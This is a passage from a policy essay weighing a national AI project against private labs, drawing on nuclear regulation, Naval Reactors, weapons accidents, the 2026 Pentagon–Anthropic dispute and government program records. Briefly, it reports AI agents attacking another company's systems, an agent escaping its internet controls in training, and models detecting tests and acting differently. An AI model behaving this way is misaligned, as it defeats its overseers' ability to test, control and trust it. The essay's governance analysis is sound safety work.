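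Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection, and another agency took over research and weapons. Regulators no longer had a duty to get more reactors built, though they still cared about owners' costs, as the delay at Davis-Besse later showed.

A national AI project without a separate regulator would have a worse conflict of interest than the Atomic Energy Commission had. Most of the power reactors the commission licensed belonged to utilities, so it could refuse an application without stopping its own work.

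### Blame and bad news

The commission is also an example of officials avoiding blame. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst plausible reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In 1964, with the Price-Anderson Act due for renewal, it asked Brookhaven National Laboratory for an update. Reactors had grown, and the new worst case was as many as 45,000 deaths. The commission decided not to publish the figure and released the study only in 1973, when critics threatened to sue for it.

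Its officials had a reasonable argument. The estimate assumed that all the safety systems failed and did not indicate how likely that was, so newspapers would probably have misused it. But the estimate would also have embarrassed the officials who made this argument.

Officials get blamed immediately for publishing an alarming estimate but rarely get credit for preventing an accident, because nobody sees an accident that didn't happen. Company managers have a similar reason not to write down their fears, but in a classified AI project, an employee who told the public about a failed safety test could also be committing a crime. Congressional oversight might uncover such a test if legislators knew to ask about it.

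### Enforcing rules against a public body

Even with a separate regulator, a state project might obey the regulator's rules less well than a company would. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested this for two US environmental laws by comparing publicly and privately owned facilities that do much the same work. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities (89% government-owned) from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for factors including size, past violations, state, year, and the poverty and ethnic makeup of the county.

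| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any air violation during a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any penalty for an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
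| A fine for an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke air pollution rules in a given year, so a 9% increase is only about one percentage point.

Konisky and Teodoro expected this pattern for several reasons. A company can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. A regulator can threaten to close a company, but the Environmental Protection Agency can't close the U.S. Navy. A fine on a public agency falls on the same public the regulator is supposed to protect. Public agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority lost in court over its Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish, and then got Congress to exempt the dam.

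The study has important limits. Public hospitals and utilities may have harder jobs than private ones, and adjusting for county conditions only partly corrects for this. When Konisky and Teodoro added other kinds of large polluters, public facilities still had more air violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water utilities concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro think its figures show several differences. Konisky also warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

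Most of the public owners were local governments. Federal agencies owned only 15 of the 346 public power plants and 73 of the 3,797 public water utilities, and a town waterworks is very different from a national AI project. I still expect the problem to be worse for the AI project, because no regulator could credibly threaten to close the country's only frontier developer while the president was relying on it.

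Fining a government project might not be legal. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in *U.S. Department of Energy v. Ohio* that Ohio couldn't fine the Department of Energy for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly permitted such fines. Congress permitted them for hazardous waste later that year, so it could remove this obstacle too.

In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible," which should trouble supporters of a national project. They suggested that people who want more regulation may do better to leave daily management in private hands.

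### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The armed forces would probably be a national project's most powerful customer. In 2026 the Pentagon had a chance to show how it treats a developer that limits military use of its AI.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, but Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in January that he was building "war-ready weapons and systems, not chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge", according to Angelo's *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (2026).

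On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to back down. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt its model to the military's needs. These threats conflict, since one implies that Claude is too unreliable to use and the other that it is too valuable to do without. By then Anthropic was the only company among its peers not supplying a new internal military network, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News. Having several developers therefore did not by itself protect the limits, because the Pentagon could buy from the others.

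Anthropic refused, and Hegseth carried out the first threat. On February 27 and March 3, he and Trump named the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

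The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic at a preliminary stage on March 26 and again on August 27. She called the government's evidence "slim" and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and the Fifth by giving the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", she wrote, in a passage quoted by the Daily Journal. The law in her case covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she held that openly enforcing the terms of a contract is neither.

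In April the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the second designation. It weighed the financial risk to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

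The majority's reading could have serious consequences for safety, because developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon excludes Anthropic, and contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work, but Judge Lin's ruling leaves other federal agencies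 free to use it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business.

The government's argument has some force. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. A society might reasonably want elected officials to decide how its army uses AI, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei.

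But a national project would have made this dispute much harder to see. Its director would work for the president, so he would have no contract to refuse and could hardly sue over an order to remove a safeguard. He could object in private or resign, and the president could replace him. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from using other models, but it made the disagreement public and gave two courts a reason to examine the government's actions. It also drew a response from Congress, where a defense bill under discussion in July included a ban on designating an American company merely because it declined contract terms.

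### What a president could change

The president would also decide how fast a national project moved. On September 29, 2026, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. Three days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". OpenAI's September pause and Amodei's call for pacing showed that at least two leading companies were more willing than Trump to slow down.

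The president might behave differently if he would get the blame for an accident. Currently, he can leave the precautions to the companies and take credit for the industry's growth. Even so, the expectation that a state project would use its lead to improve safety depends on the president wanting that, and this one has repeatedly said he doesn't.

Presidents can quickly undo each other's safety policies. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A national project founded in 2027 would come under a new president in January 2029. The new president could fire the director, cancel an internal rule about when to pause, or move researchers from safety to weapons, perhaps by secret order. Congress probably couldn't protect the director's job,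 because the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that presidents may fire the single head of an agency with significant executive power.

Such a change could also improve safety. A cautious president who inherited a reckless project could slow the whole American frontier in a day, which no president can do with five companies and no law to compel them. Companies also reverse their policies without an election, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. But the other developers didn't all rewrite their policies that day, whereas a reversal in a single project would apply to all American frontier development at once.

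### When officials are more careful than companies

Supporters of a state project can reply that officials who delay a model have no shares or stock options at stake. Civil servants are also harder to fire than most company employees, and many build careers on avoiding disasters. Elected leaders have to answer to voters for an accident, while a founder with special voting shares can keep his job.

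One example of this kind of caution is Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of its safety, although the company repeatedly pressed her to approve it. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children abroad. In 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal.

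But Kelsey was responsible for judging the drug, not for delivering it. The NASA managers who argued for launching Challenger were also civil servants with similar pay and job protection, but their agency had promised launches. They probably behaved differently from Kelsey more because of what they were responsible for than because of who employed them. The reply is therefore convincing for a public regulator but much less so for a public developer.

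Elections are a weaker safeguard against AI disasters than they seem. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 in later damage. A second-term president can't run again, and an election defeat wouldn't make up for the harm from a large enough AI catastrophe.

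Good institutional design could strengthen the reply. Congress could put safety decisions in a separate body with its own budget and no delivery date, as the Columbia investigators recommended after studying Naval Reactors, the office that runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. This body would need the power to stop a training run, since fines have little effect on a public agency. The burden of proving whether a run was safe enough would fall on the project's managers rather than on worried engineers.

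The main limits on military use and domestic surveillance would have to be set by statute, so that a president couldn't remove them by order. The statute should also let outsiders sue when the project ignores those limits, because the project's director won't sue the president. Employees would need a protected way to report concealed test results to someone outside the project.

These measures would make the project slower and more expensive, so a president in a hurry would have reasons to resist them. Congress would also have to keep funding the safety body through years when nothing went wrong, and Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters would give it little credit for that.

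## Safety records of state nuclear programs

Advocates of a state AI project cite the U.S. Navy's nuclear reactors, which have run since the 1950s without a reactor accident. Critics cite nuclear bombs that fell out of aircraft, false warnings of Soviet attack, and weapons plants that will take decades to clean up. The federal government was responsible for all of these, often in the same years, so state control alone can't explain why the Navy's reactor record is so much better than the others.

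### The Navy's reactors

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, is a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy. Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, founded it in 1948, and its first submarine, Nautilus, put to sea in 1955. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reported that it was operating 97 reactors at the end of 2024 and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor in service for one year). A later military news item, DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, gives a total of more than 7,700. The program says it has never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

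Radiation doses are also very low. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) gives average 2025 doses of 0.009 rem for shipyard workers and 0.006 rem for people on ships and at bases. The legal limit for American workers is 5 rem a year, and nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in any year since 1980. The workforce's total dose was about 2% of the 1966 peak, although the Navy now has 17% more nuclear ships.

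In the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, a small headquarters staff of engineers makes all the major technical decisions and sets the standards for everyone else. Its representative at each shipyard reports to the director in Washington, not to the shipyard's managers. The director's term is eight years, so most directors serve under more than one president. Only eight people have held the job since 1948, though one left after three years to become the Navy's top officer.

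Every operator spends 24 weeks in a classroom and 24 weeks training on a working reactor, and must qualify on that reactor before going to sea. Headquarters examines all officers again before they can become engineering officers. The office is also responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so its engineers can't leave a problem for another agency to handle when the ship is retired.

The program has an unusual way of handling small faults. Technicians must stop any work that could lead to a fault, which Mueller and colleagues say includes anything involving radiation "that could have been done better". More serious faults count as incidents, which the director reviews personally. As the work improved, the program kept widening its definition of an incident to include smaller mistakes, so that people would still have something to report and learn from. The drawback is that nobody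 can use the number of incidents to tell whether safety has improved.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle, compared NASA with Naval Reactors and two other organizations that had largely avoided accidents. It based its call for an independent technical authority partly on Naval Reactors, and it praised the way the program's leaders ask for dissenting opinions. At Naval Reactors, if nobody disagrees with a proposal, management has to examine it critically itself. By 2003 the program had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, while the board found that NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers.

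Most of the evidence for this record comes from the program itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't license naval reactors, and the two favorable outside reviews that Mueller and colleagues describe date from 1983 and 1991. The program's table of injury claims is also incomplete. In 2020 officials discovered that it had left out 73 claims from veterans, 43 of them successful. Since 2023 they have left out new veterans' claims because they think the Department of Veterans Affairs approves them without scientific justification. Veterans filed 1,640 claims in 2025 alone and won 128, while the whole table lists 73 awards. The Navy may be right about the science, since most of these veterans received less than 1 rem in their careers and cancer is common anyway, but it is still deciding which injuries to count in its own safety report.

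Neither of the two submarine losses that people sometimes count against the program was a reactor accident. Thresher sank during a deep dive in April 1963 with 129 men aboard, probably after a pipe burst and let in seawater. Its reactor probably shut itself down, as designed, but this left the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. A submarine can therefore be unsafe even when its reactor meets reactor safety standards. Two months after Thresher sank, the Navy began SUBSAFE, a program that certifies the parts of a submarine that keep water out. Scorpion, which had not been certified under SUBSAFE, sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, and investigators never established why.

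### Bombs, missiles and false warnings

The Defense Department lists 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion, though the ordinary explosives inside the bombs went off in many of them. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the list with critical comments. These are the four best-known cases:

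- Goldsboro, North Carolina, January 1961. A B-52 bomber broke up in the air and two hydrogen bombs fell out, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps that would have armed it.
- Palomares, Spain, January 1966. A B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with the tanker refueling it. The ordinary explosives in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over farmland. The Navy took until April to recover another from the sea.
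- Thule, Greenland, January 1968. A B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near an American base. All four of its bombs burned, and workers removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water.
- Damascus, Arkansas, September 1980. A repairman dropped a heavy socket from a wrench into a missile silo, where it punctured a fuel tank. About eight hours later the fuel exploded, killing one man and throwing the warhead about 600 feet.

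The Pentagon's summary of the Goldsboro accident doesn't mention how close the bomb came to exploding. In 1969 an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety devices, reviewed the accident and concluded in a memo that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public first saw the memo in 2013.

The list grew from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 as officials reconsidered what belonged on it, according to *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014). It still omits four failed launches of Thor rockets at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. It also excludes the deadliest accident at an American missile site, a 1965 fire in an Arkansas silo that killed 53 workers, because the missile had no warhead at the time. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in incidents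 of some kind between 1950 and 1968.

The dates on the list are more encouraging, since 31 of the 32 accidents happened by 1968, the year the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. The Pentagon gave the accidents at Palomares and Thule as one reason for stopping, along with the cost of the flights and the arrival of better missiles. So the Air Force did learn from accidents, though it continued the flights for two years after Palomares.

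The warning systems also had accidents. On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack after someone fed data from a simulated attack into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without him aboard. Officers checked with the radar stations and satellites, which showed no attack, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

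On June 3, 1980, the displays showed incoming missiles again, and bomber crews started their engines. A cheap computer chip had failed in a device that continually sent test messages to other command posts. The messages should have reported zero missiles, but the chip replaced some zeros with twos. The same thing happened three days later while engineers were looking for the cause. People caught all three false alarms in time because they could compare the warnings with independent sensors.

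Attention to nuclear weapons faded after the Cold War. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people had failed to check the warheads, including an officer on the plane who inspected only the wing carrying the missiles without nuclear warheads. Nobody knew the weapons were missing for about 36 hours. In 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's civilian and military heads after this and another mistake involving nuclear weapon parts.

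### Sagan's test of two theories

The political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare two theories of accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). High reliability theory holds that a well-run organization can operate dangerous technology with almost no serious accidents. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in 1984, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that a failure spreads too quickly for people to step in.

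| Subject | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders can put safety first | Safety competes with readiness, budgets and careers |
| Backup systems | They compensate for parts that fail | They add complexity and can hide faults |
| Discipline and training | They produce reliable behavior | People can't train for accidents nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Organizations correct their mistakes | Blame and secrecy distort what they learn |

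Sagan chose nuclear weapons because he expected them to be a hard test for normal accident theory. The military had money, discipline and a strong reason to prevent accidents, and no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by mistake. If he still found many close calls that came about in the way Perrow described, that would support the theory.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* documents many close calls in the US nuclear program, several from the Cuban missile crisis. On October 28, 1962, a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Tampa, Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Officers waited for an explosion, but none came. In 1979, the air defense headquarters again mistook simulated data for a real attack.

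The bomber that crashed at Thule was part of a backup system for the base's warning radar. The Air Force feared that the Soviet Union would destroy the radar at the start of a war, so it kept a B-52 nearby whose crew could report whether the base still existed. But the plane carried hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed on the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the plane at the same moment, exactly as they expected in a Soviet attack. The bombs' designers had made such an explosion very unlikely, but the flights still created a risk of a false alarm that their planners apparently hadn't considered.

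Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the history better, and that the country owed its safety partly to luck. Todd La Porte, one of the main high reliability researchers, replied that Sagan had exaggerated the conflict between the theories, since his own group had never claimed that good organizations could avoid accidents forever. Normal accident theory is hard to disprove, because its supporters can attribute any long period without a disaster to luck. The fall in weapons accidents after 1968 fits high reliability theory better. Perrow put nuclear power plants among the systems most prone to accidents, so the Navy's seventy years of running reactors without a reactor accident also fit high reliability theory better.

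The Columbia investigators used high reliability theory to describe the culture NASA needed, and normal accident theory to warn that adding more layers of protection isn't always the best choice.

### The plants that made the weapons

The factories that supplied the arsenal have the worst safety record of the three programs. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium from 1944 until the late 1980s. Between 1944 and 1951 it released more than 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, compared with fewer than 30 in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. People who lived downwind did not learn this until 1986, when the Department of Energy published thousands of pages of old records. Hanford also has 177 underground tanks that held about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste, and dozens have probably leaked. Work began in 2002 on a plant to turn the waste into glass,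 but the plant did not process any tank waste until October 2025.

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear bombs and had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes, even though it belonged to the federal government. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

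The Department of Energy now estimates that its remaining environmental cleanup will cost more than $500 billion, mostly because of weapons production. Hanford accounts for the largest share. The estimate has tended to rise even though the department spends billions of dollars on cleanup each year.

The Soviet equivalent of Hanford was Mayak, in the southern Urals. On September 29, 1957, a tank of liquid waste exploded there after its cooling system failed and the waste dried out and overheated. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of this fell close to the plant, but about a tenth drifted over the countryside. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people from their homes over the next two years, many without a proper explanation. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989.

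The deadliest reactor accident in the United States also happened in a government program. The Army wanted small reactors to power remote bases, and tested one called SL-1 in Idaho. On January 3, 1961, three men were preparing it to restart. One pulled the central control rod out too far by hand, and within a fraction of a second the reactor's power surged and turned its cooling water to steam. All three died. The design allowed one man to cause this by moving a single rod, and the control rods had been sticking for months.

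### Why the Navy did better

The Army and Navy reactors are worth comparing because they had so much in common. Both were small reactors run by ordinary servicemen, and both came under the Atomic Energy Commission when it had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. But the Army had nothing like Rickover's headquarters, and SL-1 kept running with a fault that everyone on the site knew about.

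A similar comparison with the Soviet navy suggests that reactor type wasn't decisive either. Most Soviet nuclear submarines used pressurized water reactors, as American ones do, and the Soviet state controlled their design, construction and operation. In July 1961 the cooling system of the submarine K-19 failed at sea. Its builders, rushing to catch up with the Americans, had not fitted a backup. The crew improvised one inside the reactor compartment, and eight men died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1985 another Soviet submarine's reactor exploded during refueling and killed ten people. The Soviet navy used the same type of reactor as the American navy and answered to an even more powerful state, but it was in a hurry and had weaker technical control.

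Organization is only part of the explanation, because the Navy's engineers also had an easier goal. Safety and military usefulness mostly required the same things, since a submarine with a damaged reactor can't fight. The crew live a short walk from the reactor, and foreign countries would close their ports to the ships after a serious leak. The people in charge of nuclear weapons had to make sure that a bomb would always work when the president ordered it and never go off otherwise. Locks and separate storage make an accident less likely but can delay a launch, while keeping armed bombers in the air speeds up a launch but makes an accident more likely. The people running the weapons plants had even less reason to be careful. They had production targets to meet, much of the harm would appear years later outside the fence, and secrecy kept the neighbors from complaining. The same secrecy hid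 government radiation experiments on people.

The contrast still exists inside the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which includes Naval Reactors and also runs the weapons laboratories and plants. When the NNSA reviewed itself for the faults found at NASA after the Columbia shuttle disaster, it left out Naval Reactors because of that office's "already established and recognized strong safety program".

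Private companies do much of the work even in the Navy's program. Two private shipyards build all the nuclear ships, and a contractor runs the government's naval reactor laboratories. The state supplies an office, Naval Reactors, that understands the technology as well as the builders do and can reject their work. This supports the case for a strong public authority over AI, but such an authority could oversee three companies as well as it could oversee one. It would have less control than Naval Reactors has, because Naval Reactors is the shipyards' only customer for nuclear ships, while AI developers have millions of other customers and might try to please them first.

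### Conditions that frontier AI does and doesn't share

Either a national AI project or a private lab could copy the director's long tenure, the training and the reporting of small faults. The technical conditions would be much harder to copy.

| Condition | Naval reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Settled design | Pressurized water in almost every ship since the 1950s | New models every few months, with abilities nobody specified |
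| Known failure modes | Engineers can calculate most of the ways a core could overheat | Developers discover many failures only after training |
| Slow change | Heavy components take four to eight years to make | A leading model is out of date within months |
| Testing before use | Prototypes on land | Cheap and repeatable, but some models notice the tests |

Frontier AI compares worst with naval reactors in how well its failure modes are known. Engineers understood the physics that governs a reactor's behavior before they built Nautilus, but nobody can yet calculate from a model's weights what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI learned that its agents would attack another company's systems when they did so in July 2026. Requiring operators to follow procedures word for word also helps only if someone knows the right procedure.

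AI and naval reactors are more evenly matched on testing. A developer can run the same model through a million simulated situations and keep a complete log, which no reactor engineer could do with a real core. However, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise with a prototype reactor on land. AI can also cause harm before it is deployed. The OpenAI agent that escaped its internet controls in September 2026 was still in training, so testing the finished model would have been too late.

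Naval Reactors changed slowly partly by choice. In its first years it had no settled design, so it built two kinds of reactor and tried both at sea. The Navy soon gave up the one that used liquid metal as a coolant. Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years* reports that the Navy had only four nuclear submarines in operation ten years after the program began. These early years are the part of the program's history most relevant to AI, and they show that a state can develop a new and dangerous technology safely during an arms race. But Rickover could wait for a working prototype, and the engineers had a good theory of what could go wrong. An AI project that had to beat China within two or three years would have neither the time to wait nor such a theory.

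### Judging a record that has no disaster in it

A record of 7,700 reactor-years without an accident rules out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 1 in 2,600 per reactor-year. At that rate, the 97 reactors in service would have an accident roughly every 27 years. The limit follows from the chance of getting through n reactor-years without an accident, which is about e^(−pn) if p is the yearly chance of an accident in each reactor. This falls to 5% when pn = 3.

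American commercial power plants have had one core meltdown at a large reactor, Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If naval reactors melted down at the same rate, the Navy would still have had about a 21% chance of reaching 7,700 reactor-years without a meltdown, so these figures alone aren't enough to conclude that naval reactors are less likely to melt down. The case for the Navy's safety depends more on its low radiation doses and on outside investigators' observations of its working habits.

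The same calculation gives much weaker results for the other records. None of the Pentagon's 32 weapons accidents caused a nuclear explosion, which is consistent with a chance of up to about 9% per accident. The shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster, which was consistent with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. By the time of the Columbia inquiry, the shuttle had suffered two fatal accidents in 113 flights, according to Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described NASA's managers as "conditioned by success", because each safe landing after a foam strike had made the next strike seem less dangerous.

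A national AI project founded in 2027 would have three years of experience by 2030. Even if its chance of causing a disaster were 63% a year, it would have a 5% chance of getting through those three years without one, so its managers could not learn much from a clean record. A false warning that led to nuclear war, or an AI that permanently escaped control, would also leave few people alive to revise the risk estimates.

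Close calls provide more evidence because there are more of them, but they are useful only if people report them and others can read the reports. The engineers who improved the safety devices on American bombs knew about the switch at Goldsboro within a few years of the accident, but outsiders trying to judge how well the government looked after its weapons had to wait more than half a century for the memo.

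## How governments have managed fast-moving technology programs

Naval reactors changed slowly, but a national AI project would need a government that can manage a technology while it is changing fast.

Competence here means being able to reach the technical goal, reach it on time, and change course when the technology changes. A program can have some of these abilities without the others. It might deliver what it promised ten years late, or deliver on time a machine that is already obsolete. All three matter for safety, because a project that falls behind has no lead that would let it slow down for safety work, and one that can't change course may keep testing for the dangers of older models.

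Governments can fund research and let others choose the methods, buy finished products from companies, or run the work themselves, with officials making the technical decisions. A single national project would need the government to direct the work, even if companies carried it out, but most of the famous successes relied heavily on funding research and buying products.

### Why three famous programs worked

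In 1942 nobody knew the best way to make material for an atomic bomb, so the Manhattan Project built plants for several methods at once. None of its three methods of enriching uranium was good enough alone, and engineers eventually fed the output of one into the next. The project also produced plutonium, but in the summer of 1944 Los Alamos found that this plutonium would go off too early in the gun-type bomb planned for it. The laboratory dropped that design and reorganized within weeks around implosion, which a small group had been studying since 1943. The implosion bomb worked a year later. The project could change course quickly because it had already paid for an alternative that many of its scientists had doubted.

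The Apollo program's goal stayed the same for eight years. President Kennedy asked for a moon landing in May 1961, and NASA achieved it in July 1969 for about $25 billion, most of which went to private contractors. NASA could divide the work into parts and specify each one years ahead because engineers already understood the physics of getting to the moon, but AI developers have no comparable theory to plan from.

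Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines, worked mostly through purchases. Beginning in May 2020, it backed six vaccines based on three technologies. The government paid for doses and factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Its $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses from Pfizer, however, was payable only if regulators authorized the vaccine and the company delivered it. Regulators authorized two vaccines that December, seven months after the program began. That was unusually fast, though the program benefited from decades of earlier research and missed its target for vaccinations by the end of the year. When one company's vaccine gave weak results in older people, work on the others continued.

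A single AI project could include rival teams, as the Manhattan Project did. Operation Warp Speed could rely on companies that wanted to prove each other wrong, but the director of a single project would have to keep funding approaches he expected to fail.

### The programs people forget

HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, is the best-known recent failure. It opened on October 1, 2013, and only six people enrolled on the first day. The agency in charge had coordinated dozens of contractors itself, with little experience of software on that scale. Contractors later told Congress that testing of the whole system had begun only about two weeks before the launch. A small rescue team, including engineers from technology companies, had the site working for most users by December. The government was able to bring in skilled people quickly, but did so only after the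 launch had failed publicly.

Examples like these can't show how often governments succeed, because people are more likely to remember the successes. Suppose 30 of 100 programs succeed, and people still talk about 20 of the successes but only 10 of the failures. Two-thirds of the programs they remember will be successes, although the true rate is 30%. A fair comparison would include all similar programs.

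The Government Accountability Office audits federal programs for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers close to the whole class of major American weapons programs. It includes 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs, worth more than $2.4 trillion, but excludes classified ones. Major programs now take an average of just over 12 years from their start to their first usable capability. The 43 that have already delivered took 11 years on average, and 17 that haven't are expected to take nearly 12 and a half. Six more have no new delivery date, so the average will probably rise.

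Estimated costs for the major programs, which last for decades, rose by $51.8 billion, or roughly 2%, in a single year. The estimates rose for 46 of the 72 programs with figures. In late 2025 an Air Force official recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion.

GAO blames much of this on requirements that the Pentagon fixes years in advance, so a weapon may be obsolete when it arrives. The successful companies it studied develop a basic version first and revise their requirements as they learn. The Pentagon has a faster route, meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full production within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) adds that the most expensive programs have consistently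 exceeded their estimates since 1990.

These figures are mainly about government purchasing, since private companies build the weapons, and a fighter jet needs factories and flight tests that an AI model doesn't. They also don't show that private projects do better. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 large projects, public and private, met both their budget and their schedule. Judging private AI development by OpenAI and Anthropic also makes it look more successful than it is, because most companies in the field fell behind or closed.

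### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The most relevant cases are two state programs that tried to build intelligent machines in the 1980s. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project in 1982. The ministry wanted computers that could reason from stored knowledge and eventually translate languages or converse with people. The designers committed to logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. They planned to run these programs on special computers that used many processors at once.

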